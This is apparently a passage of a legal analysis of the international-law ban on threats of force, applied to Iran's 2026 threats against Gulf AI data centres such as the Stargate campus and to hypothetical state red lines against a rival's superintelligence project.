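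Kleczkowska is more pessimistic. She counts only what states and international organisations themselves called threats, and most of her examples are complaints by the target. This method keeps her own opinions out of the sample, but it cannot measure how often states protest, because it leaves out threats that everybody ignored. Within these limits, she finds that threatened states do complain, and that governments accused of making threats rarely defend themselves with legal arguments.

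In a smaller study, *Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part II*, Hood and Cormier (2024) assess the legality of selected nuclear threats, including Soviet messages during the 1956 Suez crisis, American threats against Iran in 2006 and Russian threats against NATO in 2022. They conclude that every example that met the legal definition of a threat was likely illegal. Yet powerful states continued to make such threats throughout the period despite the ban.

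### The United States and North Korea, 2017–18

The exchange between President Trump and North Korea shows how far two governments can go in threatening each other without either invoking the ban. In August 2017, after new UN sanctions over its weapons tests, North Korea promised "physical action". Trump replied that further threats, rather than an attack, would be met with "fire and fury". Since a threat alone gives no right to use force, his reply as worded fails the 1996 test.

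In September, Trump told the General Assembly that if the United States had to defend itself or its allies, it would have "no choice but to totally destroy North Korea". This was closer to the law because the trigger was now self-defence, but destroying a whole country would very rarely be a proportionate way to stop an attack. North Korea's foreign minister called Trump's words a declaration of war and claimed a right to shoot down American bombers even outside North Korean airspace. Like Trump's August statement, that claim was wrong because a speech is not an armed attack.

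In October 2006 North Korea protested to the Security Council about American nuclear threats and military exercises. But in 2017 the two governments were threatening each other, so if either had accused the other of breaking Article 2(4), it would have invited the same accusation in return. This could also happen between two AI powers that publish red lines against each other's data centres.

### Panama and Greenland in 2025

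Smaller states have more reason to rely on the ban. At a press conference on 7 January 2025, Trump declined to rule out military force to gain control of the Panama Canal and Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. He was not yet in office, so the statement was not an act of the United States. In his inaugural address as president on 20 January, he said of the canal, "we're taking it back".

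Panama wrote to the UN Secretary-General, citing the Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. It asked him to bring the matter to the Security Council but did not request a meeting. Kleczkowska describes this pattern, in which a state makes a formal complaint but a very modest request. Panama had just joined the Council as an elected member, but the United States could veto any resolution against itself. The letter was still useful because it put Panama's legal position on record, so nobody could later say that Panama had accepted the threat.

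Denmark's prime minister replied in political terms that Greenland was not for sale. In a television interview in May, Trump said he did not rule out taking Greenland by force, though he did not say he would. His wording was almost the same as "we have not ruled out anything", one of the vague phrases that Roscini treats as possible threats. Denmark had a reasonable case that this was a threat, and no right of self-defence or Security Council resolution could have justified an attack on Greenland.

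### Threats that prevent violence

Romana Sadurska argued that many threats meet a weak response because governments do not object to all of them. In her view, they tend to accept a threat that a state makes for its own security or to enforce a right it has been denied, or one that is prudent and balances national interests against those of the wider community. She wrote that a threat may be "an economical guarantee against open violence".

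The best evidence for Sadurska's view is a warning that seems to have worked. In January 1991, before the war to free Kuwait, the American Secretary of State, James Baker, gave Iraq the impression that using chemical or biological weapons could bring nuclear retaliation. Iraq did not use them, and Iraqi officials later said the warning was the reason. Judge Schwebel, dissenting in the 1996 nuclear weapons case, asked whether anyone could seriously call such a threat unlawful. But the threat can be defended without Sadurska's theory, because the Security Council had already authorised force against Iraq. The main legal doubt was whether a nuclear response would have been proportionate and compatible with the laws of war.

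The Soviet threats during the Suez crisis are a harder test. After Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt, the Soviet premier threatened to use force against them, hinting at nuclear weapons, to make them withdraw. Many governments shared his aim. Hood and Cormier still judge the threats unlawful, because even if the Soviet Union was defending Egypt, a threat to Israel's existence went far beyond what that defence required. On Sadurska's approach, wide support for the aim might have excused the threats.

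Roscini replies that her conditions are political rather than legal. Like Sturchler, he does not treat silence as consent. States may stay silent because they are relieved that war did not follow, or because they are indifferent to a minor threat between two distant countries. They also ignore many actual uses of force, and few lawyers conclude that those uses were lawful. Nigel White and Robert Cryer write that "reluctant tolerance" is not evidence of *opinio juris*. They also warn that threats have a "snowballing effect" and easily lead to war.

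The reply is convincing about silence, but less so about the governments that openly defended the threats against Yugoslavia and Iraq. Those governments approved of the threats rather than just tolerating them, but their statements show only that a minority of states wants an exception for threats that enforce international obligations.

### Whether the ban is custom or a peremptory norm

Roscini and Kleczkowska draw on much the same history but disagree about whether the ban on threats is customary law. Roscini argues that it is, because states have written it into many treaties and threatening states deny or excuse what they have done. He counts China and the United States among the governments that have called the ban customary, whether on its own or together with the ban on force. Kleczkowska replies that governments nearly always offer a legal justification for using force but often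 offer none for threatening it. In 1957, for example, the Soviet Union said of its statements to Turkey, "They are not threats, but they are a warning."

That denial supports Roscini's position more than Kleczkowska's, since a government has little reason to deny making a threat unless threats are wrong. Some of Kleczkowska's evidence that states openly support threats is also weaker than it looks. Sweden, Senegal and Tunisia backed NATO's threat of air strikes in Bosnia in 1994, but the Council had authorised air power to protect the Bosnian "safe areas" the year before, so they could reasonably have thought the threat lawful. The better view is that the ban is customary law, though states enforce it poorly. Kleczkowska accepts that no custom permitting threats has replaced the ban, because states still declare their support for it.

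Taken alone, the ban on threats is probably not a peremptory norm. Under the Vienna Convention, a norm is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts that it allows no exceptions. Roscini found only six states that had treated the ban on threats as peremptory, expressly or by implication: Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia, Nauru, Nicaragua and Qatar.

Roscini's exception for threats of aggression, such as a threat to annex territory, reflects the agreement of virtually all states that these are never lawful. It is less clear whether the exception covers a threat to destroy one data centre. The threatening state would say that its aim was limited and that it wanted no territory. The target could answer that the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombing and rules out any political, economic or military justification. The target has the stronger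 argument if the threatened strike is large, but not if it would only damage a few machines.

Whether the ban on threats is peremptory does not affect the validity of an AI agreement signed under threat, because Article 52 makes a coerced treaty void either way. It does affect other states, which under the Commission's articles must refuse to recognise a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm and must not help to maintain it. If the threat was not one of aggression, the articles do not impose these duties, and other states could go on dealing with a government that had used threats to stop its rival's AI project.

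## Worked example: Iran's 2026 threats against AI data centres in the Gulf

In 2026 Iran repeatedly threatened to destroy data centres in Gulf states, and once singled out a particular AI campus. Iran was at war with the United States at the time, but the data centres were in countries that had not started the war. The usual questions still apply, though some are harder to answer than in peacetime.

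### What Iran did and said

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) describes an opening wave of close to nine hundred strikes in twelve hours that killed Iran's Supreme Leader. Iran fired back at Israel, American forces in the region and other targets in the Gulf states.

Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Banks, payment processors and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf lost service, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in the affected region (Thubron, *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad*, 2026).

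On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, declared a group of companies "legitimate targets". Novara Media's *Iran Threatens to Strike Google and Other US Tech Firms* (2026) quotes the IRGC's claim that American computing and AI companies were the "main element in designing and tracking assassination targets". TechRepublic's *Iran Threatens to Attack Apple, Google, and Other US Tech Firms* quotes its warning that, from 8 pm Tehran time on 1 April, the companies should expect "the destruction of their relevant units" for every assassination in Iran. The IRGC told employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometre to move away.

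The full list in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* includes Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Palantir, but also the bank JP Morgan, the carmaker Tesla and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. News reports usually describe the threatened companies as 18 US technology companies. On 2 April Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but Dubai's media office denied it.

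The threat to a named site came the next day, 3 April, in a video by Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, an Iranian military spokesman. He was answering President Trump, who had promised on 21 March to "obliterate" Iran's power plants if Iran did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Gulf, according to QOSHE's *Understanding the Illegality of Trump’s Iran Threats* (2026). Zolfaghari said that if the United States carried out its threats against the power plants, Iran would strike Israel's energy and communications infrastructure and "all similar companies within the region that have American shareholders". They would face "complete and utter annihilation".

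Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026) describes the rest of the video. A map zooms in on what looks like empty desert in Abu Dhabi, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." A night-vision view of the same spot then shows the Stargate campus, which G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The campus is projected to cost more than $30 billion and was not yet running in April.

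Trump withdrew the threat against the power plants on 7 April. A ceasefire took effect the next day but did not hold. On 7 July Iranian forces struck three tankers, and the United States bombed Iran the same night.

Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and a former IRGC commander, issued two further warnings in the autumn. On 11 October he warned that a return to heavy fighting would bring attacks on cables, data centres and AI sites across the region, according to Associated Press' *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). In a CNN interview reported on 30 November, he said that Iran would hit data centres that American companies are building in the Middle East if Trump resumed the war. Landymore (2026), in *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*, quotes him as saying in the interview, "This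 time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers."

### Speaker, wording and condition

All the speakers spoke for the state. Reporters describe Zolfaghari as speaking for either the IRGC or the Khatam al-Anbiya Headquarters, which directs Iran's joint military operations, and both are state organs. Rezaei holds one of the country's most senior security posts. An adviser would still want the original Persian, because the translations differ on the condition attached to the threat. In the Associated Press version, Rezaei's October threat takes effect if heavy fighting returns, a condition Iran could meet by restarting the fighting itself. The headline of *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, makes the threat depend on an attack on Iran.

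The wording is more explicit than anything the crew of the CGX rig heard in 2000. The phrase "legitimate targets" alone might be a legal opinion about the companies, but the IRGC added a deadline, a promise of destruction and an evacuation radius. The video's pictures and caption identify Stargate and leave little doubt about which building Iran meant, although the general's quoted words do not mention it.

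Some commentators doubted that Iran could carry out its threats. Tom's Hardware asked why Iran had not already struck Stargate if it could, and Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, notes that Rezaei gave no evidence for predicting a crash worse than that of 1929. The UAE could reasonably dismiss the predicted crash and still take the drone threat seriously, since drones had reached Amazon's buildings a month before the video. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) makes the same point about credibility and quotes a researcher who calls commercial data centres "large, relatively fragile" and without air defences of their own.

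The condition is unusual because the threatened country could not meet it. Iran wanted the United States not to attack Iranian power plants, but the data centre it threatened was in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE does not control US military action. Iran may have hoped that the Gulf states would appeal to Washington. Even so, a threat to use force on the UAE's territory is still a threat against the UAE when the demand is addressed to another state.

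The threatened act would plainly be a use of force against the UAE, even though most of the companies on the IRGC's list are American.

### Why the site's location decides the case

Iran's legal argument begins with a strong claim of self-defence, which it made under Article 51 in a letter to the UN Secretary-General. The United States justified the February strikes as anticipatory self-defence against Iran's nuclear programme, but *Gulf States and Iran* (Redaelli and Bultrini, 2026) reports that international lawyers have strongly rejected that justification. Khachatryan accepts that Iran's first response, against Israeli military installations and American forces in the region, began as lawful self-defence.

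To apply the 1996 test, suppose that the United States had bombed the power plants in April and Iran had then destroyed Stargate. The bombing would have been an armed attack by the United States. Destroying an unfinished campus in Abu Dhabi would not have stopped any raids, so it would not have been necessary, and it would not have been aimed at the attacker.

Iran's best argument, which has some merit, is that the companies took part in the attack. According to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), Pentagon networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks, and several news organisations reported that the American military used the AI model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to help identify targets in Iran. But the International Court of Justice held in the 2003 oil platforms case that a state pleading self-defence must identify specific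 attacks and show how the target was connected to them. Nobody has shown that the Gulf sites were used for this work, and Stargate was not operating.

The wording of the threats also undermines the argument. A site's connection to an attack depends on what its computers do, but Zolfaghari's threat covered companies with American shareholders, which would include many businesses that have nothing to do with the war. The IRGC promised one demolition for each assassination, which is the language of armed reprisal.

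Legal commentators have reached similar conclusions about the strikes Iran carried out. Khachatryan distinguishes the missiles aimed at American bases in Qatar, Bahrain and the UAE from the drones that hit an Abu Dhabi gas complex and a Dubai hotel, and says the drone strikes cannot be justified as self-defence. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Restrain Becomes Complicity* condemns the American attack but also holds that Iran's response could not lawfully extend to civilian objects in third states. If such strikes were unlawful, threatening another one was also unlawful.

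### What hosting American forces changes

The UAE is not an ordinary bystander, because it hosts Al Dhafra Air Base, from which the United States flies advanced aircraft. Iranian officials said that any territory or airspace "utilized to support aggressors" was a legitimate target. The Gulf states replied that they had given Iran repeated assurances. The head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, their regional organisation, said they had told Tehran they would not allow their territory or airspace to be used for operations against it, according to The New Arab's *Why Iran cannot legally justify its attacks*.

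Redaelli and Bultrini work through four possible situations. The last column below applies their reasoning to an AI campus.

| What the host state did | May Iran strike the base? | May Iran strike a commercial AI campus? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed its bases to American operations | No | No |
| Let American forces move troops, weapons or fuel through them | No, only non-forcible countermeasures | No |
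| Let American forces launch attacks from them | Yes, as far as needed to stop the base contributing | Only if the campus itself is helping the attacks |
| Joined in the attacks with its own forces | Yes | Only if it is a military target and striking it would help to stop the attacks |

The third row is the most disputed. Under the General Assembly's 1974 definition, a state that lets another use its territory for aggression commits aggression itself, but that is not automatically an armed attack by the host. Redaelli and Bultrini would let Iran strike a base whose loss would materially impede the raids. Marko Milanovic, whose view Opinio Juris' *Attacking Foreign Bases in Self-Defence* (2026) discusses, thinks that even Iran's strikes on the bases were not necessary or proportionate, largely because the Americans had mostly not used them to attack Iran. This dispute is about runways and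 launchers, and other infrastructure in the host country is much harder to justify as a target on either view.

The fourth row may also apply, because the Wall Street Journal reported that the UAE had responded to the Iranian attacks with air strikes on infrastructure in Iran. Iran had begun firing at the UAE on 28 February. If the Emirati strikes were a necessary and proportionate response, they were self-defence, and a state has no right to use force in self-defence against them. If the UAE went further than it needed to, Iran would have a better claim to self-defence against Emirati forces, though still not against a building site.

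Iranian state television has described the UAE as a partner in the war. In July, Press TV's *US 'rewards' UAE with expanded AI access* (2026) presented wider Emirati access to American AI as a reward for standing "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Trump. Receiving chips from a state at war with Iran is not an attack on Iran, even if the chips are a reward.

### A threat in answer to a threat

Trump threatened first. According to The Intercept (2026), he announced on 5 April that the coming Tuesday would be "Power Plant Day, and Bridge Day", and said the next day that every Iranian power plant would be "burning, exploding, and never to be used again". On 7 April he wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". In Axios' *Trump's Iran threats raise moral stakes for military members* (2026), Rachel VanLandingham, a former legal adviser at US Central Command, said this threat was itself a war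 crime, a view that rests on the ban on threats meant mainly to terrorise civilians.

The American threats very probably violated Article 2(4) as well. They continued an attack that had no good basis in self-defence, and destroying every power plant in a country would exceed almost any defensive need.

That does not make Iran's answer lawful, because a state may answer a threat only with a defensive one. Iran could lawfully have warned that it would attack the aircraft, ships and launch sites involved in a raid on its power plants. Its 3 April threat was unlawful because of the target it chose.

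The 1996 test has no exception for successful threats, so even proof that the Stargate video made Trump back down four days later would not satisfy it. The video may have contributed, but there is no evidence that it did. Manila Bulletin's *Trump statements about Iran raise questions about international law* (2026) observes that Trump's actions often fall short of his rhetoric, and Iran accepted a two-week ceasefire the night he backed down.

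### Whether the ban survives the start of a war

By April, Iran and the United States had been exchanging fire for more than a month. One could argue that Article 2(4) no longer applied, since it regulates the decision to go to war, and that only the laws of war governed what followed. On this view, a belligerent that announces its next target does not add to a breach already under way.

The 1996 opinion weighs against the argument that the law of armed conflict replaces the Charter once fighting starts, because the judges applied both to nuclear threats and did not suggest any such replacement. The argument still has some practical force between Iran and the United States, because a court judging the whole campaign would have little reason to rule separately on each warning.

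That argument is much weaker between Iran and the UAE. On 11 March the Security Council adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)* by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. Paragraph 4 demands that Iran stop its attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan, and paragraph 5 demands that it "immediately and unconditionally cease from any provocation or threats to neighboring States". The Council therefore treated threats as a distinct wrong during a war, which it has seldom done even in peacetime.

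The resolution has weaknesses as a precedent. It does not cite Article 2(4), and its phrase "provocation or threats" covers more than threats of force. It does not mention Chapter VII either, although "demands" usually signals a binding decision. It also omits the American and Israeli attack. The Times of Israel's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "blatant misuse" of the Council, and Khachatryan thinks the complaint about one-sidedness is sound. The omission reflects the power of the American veto, but it does not give Iran a right to threaten the UAE.

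The UAE's foreign ministry welcomed the Security Council's demand about threats in *UAE Welcomes UN Security Council Adoption of Resolution Condemning Iran’s Attacks* (2026), issued on the day of the vote and three weeks before the Stargate video. A written protest about the video itself would strengthen any later claim.

Rezaei's threats raise a different difficulty because they came after the heaviest fighting had stopped. Khachatryan argues that a ceasefire ends the armed attack for the purposes of Article 51, so only a new armed attack can justify later force. Iran can reply that the United States has blockaded Iranian ports since April and that a blockade is itself a use of force. That argument strengthens Iran's case for using force against the American navy, but not for striking a data centre in the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

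If Iran carried out the threat, the UAE could defend itself and ask others for help. The United Kingdom had already announced on 1 March that it would intercept drones and missiles aimed at countries not previously involved in the conflict, and Just Security considers such measures lawful.

### Data centres under the laws of war

A state that is entitled to use force may still attack only military objectives. Under the usual definition, an object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre that processes targeting data can qualify even if banks also use it. The attacker must then weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and the harm from attacking a data centre can spread far beyond the site. Amazon's customers lost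 payments and deliveries, and some lost data permanently.

Based on public information, it is uncertain whether the Amazon sites were military objectives. The American military uses Amazon's cloud but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The case that Stargate was a military objective is weaker. An attacker may consider an object's intended future use, but would need evidence of a planned military use, and a contract to run commercial AI models is not such evidence.

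Rezaei's explanation makes the problem worse, because the aim he stated on CNN was to wreck the American capital market so that no family's investments would escape. Economic loss is not a military advantage in the ordinary sense. The United States takes a broader view than most countries of when "war-sustaining" infrastructure is a lawful target. VanLandingham calls this view "pretty stretched", but Iran could cite it against the United States. Even that view covers only assets that keep a war effort going, and a fall in share prices would not obviously weaken that effort.

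The IRGC's warning to employees and neighbours counts in its favour, since an attacker must give civilians effective warning where circumstances permit. But a warning does not turn a civilian building into a lawful target. The same rules apply to the United States, which responded to the strikes on Gulf data centres by attacking one in Iran, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026). The legality of that strike also depends on how the building was being used.

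### What happened to the Emirati project

Stargate is part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus that the UAE announced during Trump's visit in 2025. In September, Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari (2026) reported for Reuters that the UAE was quietly changing the plan because of the war. Four of their anonymous sources said the single 26-square-kilometre site would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The authorities were also considering air defences and putting some buildings underground.

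The project has therefore changed but not stopped. The UAE had made a major concession for it, agreeing to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to American chips. Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* also expects the Gulf states to press on, because their reasons for building have not changed. However, The Next Web reports that insurers and lenders are reassessing the risk of such sites, and cites an analyst who wondered who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy.

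If the UAE claimed compensation, it would struggle to separate the cost of the threats from the cost of the strikes. Reuters' sources blamed the war in general.

### Leverage against Washington

Iran threatened these sites as leverage, not to stop a rival's AI from advancing. Every condition it set concerned American or Israeli violence, such as assassinations, raids on power plants or a renewed war, not the size of a model or the opening of a data centre campus. Rezaei told CNN that "the heart of the US economy is now right under our feet". Stephen N R reads the threat as a way to deter attacks on Iran, much as Iran has long used the Strait of Hormuz.

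An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) instead treats Iran's strikes on Qatari gas facilities and its closing of the strait as an offensive against the production of AI itself, because Qatar exports helium that chip factories need. The effect on chipmakers may be real, but gas and shipping were obvious targets long before anyone built AI data centres in the Gulf. The IRGC's statement of 31 March comes closer to an objection to AI, but in it the IRGC complained that American companies were already helping to kill Iranians, which is an objection to weapons in use.

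This limits what the case can show about red lines on AI development. Other governments condemned Iran for attacking countries that had not attacked it, so their reaction does not show what they would think of a threat against a state for building superintelligence. Iran also did not have to prove that anyone had crossed a technical threshold, because the bombing of a power station is publicly visible. The UAE's response is more useful to strategists. Under threat, it kept its AI campus and began to plan for one that would be harder to hit.

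## Worked example: a declared red line against a rival's superintelligence project

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly declared that it would use force to stop a foreign AI project from advancing. Iran came closest, but its threats were conditional on American and Israeli attacks, not on the size of a model. A government may have given such a warning in private, and other countries might not learn of it for years. Until one becomes public, legal advisers have to practise on invented examples.

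### Statements by people outside government

The nearest thing to a red line is in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. The paper describes a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. It recommends that Washington run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States would intervene to keep China from reaching AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage on sabotage by "physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations".

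Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, once worked on national security in the Obama administration. At an online event in early September, he also discussed physical strikes on Chinese data centres and acknowledged that they could lead to all-out war. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, responded within days. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a news report from Taiwan, he wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and even targets in the United States.

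Neither exchange contains a threat by a state, because Stokes has left government and Hu never spoke for the Chinese government. That would change if an official adopted their language. If the Pentagon ran the CNAS exercise in secret, it would only be planning, but if it published the results with a list of Chinese sites and the conditions for striking them, China could reasonably treat the publication as a threat.

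A small change of grammar can also turn a forecast into a threat. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument for MAIM, the 2025 plan for deterrence by sabotage, as a forecast that countries will forcibly prevent rivals from racing to superintelligence. A defence minister who said "we will" instead of "countries will" would be making a threat.

An official American policy on AI incidents may appear soon. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, write that a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend the federal government's role on advanced AI. The task force is reportedly considering how Washington should respond to AI incidents. Such a policy is very different from a red line against a foreign project, but an adviser should check the recommendations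 for any promise to use force.

### Five hypothetical declarations

Suppose a head of government reads out one of the five hypothetical statements below in a televised speech. The declaring state has long-range missiles and skilled military hackers. In its rival, state X, a company is trying to build superintelligence. The two states are at peace, they have no treaty on AI, and the Security Council has not authorised force.

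| Hypothetical declaration | Verdict | Deciding step | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation warning: "We will meet an attack on our data centres with force." | Lawful, if "attack" means an armed attack | Does self-defence cover the force? | High for a bombing, moderate for the wording as it stands |
| Compute red line: "If state X starts a training run of more than 10²⁸ operations, we will destroy the site." | Unlawful threat of force | Does self-defence cover the force? | Very high |
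| Open-options statement: "All options are open to stop any state gaining superintelligence." | Unlawful if the setting shows that force is one of the options | Is it a threat? | Low for a single remark, high if the armed forces are rehearsing |
| Cyber warning: "If state X starts such a run, we will disable the run by cyber means." | Probably no breach of Article 2(4), but probably unlawful intervention | Is the threatened act force? | Moderate |
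| Chip warning: "If state X starts such a run, we will cut off its chips." | No breach of Article 2(4) | Is the threatened act force? | Very high |

### The retaliation warning

The head of government speaks for the state and plainly promises force, so the retaliation warning is lawful only if self-defence would justify that force. A missile strike that destroys a large data centre is probably grave enough to be an armed attack. In the 2003 oil platforms case, the International Court of Justice did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could be one. Stealing model weights or corrupting a training run is not an armed attack. The better view is that the warning is lawful, because most listeners would take "attack" to mean a bombing or something like it.

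The word "our" needs more care. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, they attacked Emirati and Bahraini territory, even though an American company owned the sites. The United States could defend those sites by force on the host's behalf only if the host asked for help. A safer draft would promise force against "an armed attack on data centres in our territory".

If China's foreign minister adopted Hu's proposal, the threat against bases that were launching the strikes could be lawful, but the threat against American data centres in the region would not be unless their computers were helping the attack. Many of those data centres are also in countries that would have taken no part in the attack, which is the same legal problem as in Iran's threats against the UAE. Calling the American strike a "declaration of war" would not widen China's rights, since Article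 51 depends on the attack itself, whatever it is called.

### The compute red line

The compute red line is clearly a threat of force because it names a state, a trigger and a violent response. Training a model is not an armed attack, however large the run, so the self-defence exception does not apply. Since no other exception applies either, the declaration is unlawful under the 1996 test from the day of the speech, even if no company in state X has ever planned a run of that size.

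The declaring state might object that it has threatened a company and not a country. The objection fails because the site is on state X's territory. It would also be hard to reconcile with the fear behind the red line, which assumes that a company's AI will serve its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), for example, cites a finding that Chinese military researchers viewed AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

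State X has the usual remedies for an unlawful threat, but the speech alone does not entitle it to bomb the missiles that threaten the site.

### The open-options statement

Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether the open-options statement is a threat of force. It names no country or action, and it would be hard to tell when its trigger had been met. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might not be a single event or visible to outsiders, and the same is probably true of superintelligence. A government that cannot tell when it would cross the line has less reason to feel directly threatened.

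But governments often use the phrase "all options" to remind a rival that they could attack, and very few states could build superintelligence soon. Roscini thinks such phrases can be threats, especially when officials repeat them. Using the phrase once in reply to a reporter's question is probably not a threat of force. If ministers repeat it for weeks while the air force practises bombing a mock data centre, it is a threat of force and is unlawful for the same reason as the compute red line.

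Adding the word "lawful" to "all options are open" would help a government that does not mean to threaten an attack. The phrase would still cover sanctions, diplomacy and self-defence. The rival's lawyers will notice that it leaves out a strike on a training run, which also makes it a weaker deterrent. The word would give little protection if the government were moving bombers at the same time.

### The cyber warning

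The assessment of the cyber warning depends on what "disable" means. The speaker has promised to disable the run, not the building. If that means spoiling the run so that the company must go back to a saved copy, the act is very probably not force, though confidence in this conclusion is only moderate because some governments set a lower threshold. If an official says the next day that the cooling plant "will not survive", the warning becomes a threat of force and fails in the same way as the compute red line.

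Openly promising sabotage to make state X give up its project would probably still be unlawful intervention. State X could answer with countermeasures but not with force, because a spoiled training run is not an armed attack. Wilkins quotes a prediction from the CNAS report that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The law gives some support to this prediction for reversible sabotage, but none for code that burns out thousands of chips, which could be grave enough to count as an armed attack.

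### The chip warning

Refusing to sell chips is not a use of force, so a state may also threaten to refuse. This is the only one of the five declarations with a close equivalent in current policy, since the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for the restrictions to continue. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warning fearmongering.

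Beijing is entitled to regard the restrictions as hostile, and it could challenge them under any trade agreement they breach, but it has no argument under Article 2(4). That would change only if the declaring state threatened to enforce the restrictions with warships or to bomb a factory that kept supplying state X.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the run in state X is the last stage of building a cyberweapon, and X's armed forces have orders to use it next week against the declaring state's power stations. Destroying the site would then be anticipatory force, which many lawyers accept and others reject. The declaring state would still have to show that the strike would prevent the attack. If X has already copied a working version of the model to other sites, destroying the building may not stop the attack, in which case the strike would fail the legal requirement of necessity.

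The original wording is indefensible even on these facts, because a limit of 10²⁸ operations covers every large run in state X, including one for a translation service. The declaration becomes defensible only if the declaring state rewrites it to name the coming attack.

An announced plan of conquest has only a limited effect on the legal position. If X's president says that X will use superintelligence to conquer its neighbours, X has probably made an unlawful threat of force itself. The neighbours may complain to the Security Council, take countermeasures and warn that they will resist an invasion. The announcement is also evidence of X's intent, which a large training run alone cannot provide.

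They still have no right to bomb the site, because X has attacked nobody and may be years from being able to. CNAS points out that a state with AGI would have to turn it into wealth and power, which could sometimes prove unworkable. The compute red line is therefore still unlawful, though confidence in that conclusion falls from very high to high. If X also set a date for the invasion and the model was nearly ready, the situation would look much more like the cyberweapon case.

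Delivering the red line privately, through an ambassador, does not change the conclusion, because a threat need not be public to fall under Article 2(4). It must reach its target, so if the declaring state tells its allies and takes care that X never hears, it has made no threat. A private threat is harder to prove, so X should make a record of the meeting and send a written protest that repeats the ambassador's words.

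A private threat is easier to abandon than a public one, however, so X has more reason to think it a bluff. Patell and Guest explain that a public promise is more believable because a leader who breaks it suffers "audience costs", meaning damage to reputation at home and abroad. They are writing about promises not to threaten other states, but a leader who retreats from a public threat suffers the same kind of damage. X can also give way to a private threat without public humiliation, which may sometimes make it more effective.

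Adding a 48-hour deadline makes the compute red line easier to prove but no more unlawful. The deadline matters much more for the open-options statement. "All options are open, and state X has 48 hours to stop the run" is an ultimatum, and its deadline and named target would very probably make it a threat of force, even though it doesn't mention force. The naval officer who ordered the CGX rig to leave within 12 hours didn't mention force either.

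The deadline does not make self-defence easier to plead, because whether an attack is imminent depends on what X is about to do, not on a deadline the declaring state chose. If X signed an agreement limiting its AI before the 48 hours ran out, the agreement would probably be void. If X had already invaded, however, a deadline to withdraw would help the declaring state by showing that it had given X a last chance before using force.

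### Redrafting the compute red line

A government that wants to stop state X from training a very large model can bring the wording of its red line closer to what is lawful in several ways, but each makes the red line less attractive to that government.

| Hypothetical wording | Legal result | What the declaring state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| "If state X starts a run of more than 10²⁸ operations, we will destroy the site." | Unlawful | Nothing |
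| "If state X starts such a run, we will corrupt it." | Probably outside Article 2(4), but probably unlawful intervention | Lasting damage, since X can return to a saved copy |
| "If state X is about to carry out an armed attack on us with AI, we will destroy the computers it is using." | Lawful only if the law allows anticipatory force | The power to stop the training itself |
| "If state X carries out an armed attack on us, with AI or anything else, we will defend ourselves." | Lawful | The power to stop the training, and the chance to strike first |
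| "If state X starts such a run, we will cut off its chips and ask the Security Council to act." | Lawful, if trade agreements allow it | Any threat of force without the Council's approval |

The original declaration is unlawful because of its trigger, so softening the verb or adding a reference to self-defence would not make it lawful. The declaring state has to threaten something milder or wait for a different event.

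Supporters of MAIM would say that waiting defeats the purpose, because a finished superintelligence might leave the victim unable to respond. Anyone who accepts this premise will find the lawful versions far too weak, however they are drafted, because the objection is to the law on preventive force itself.

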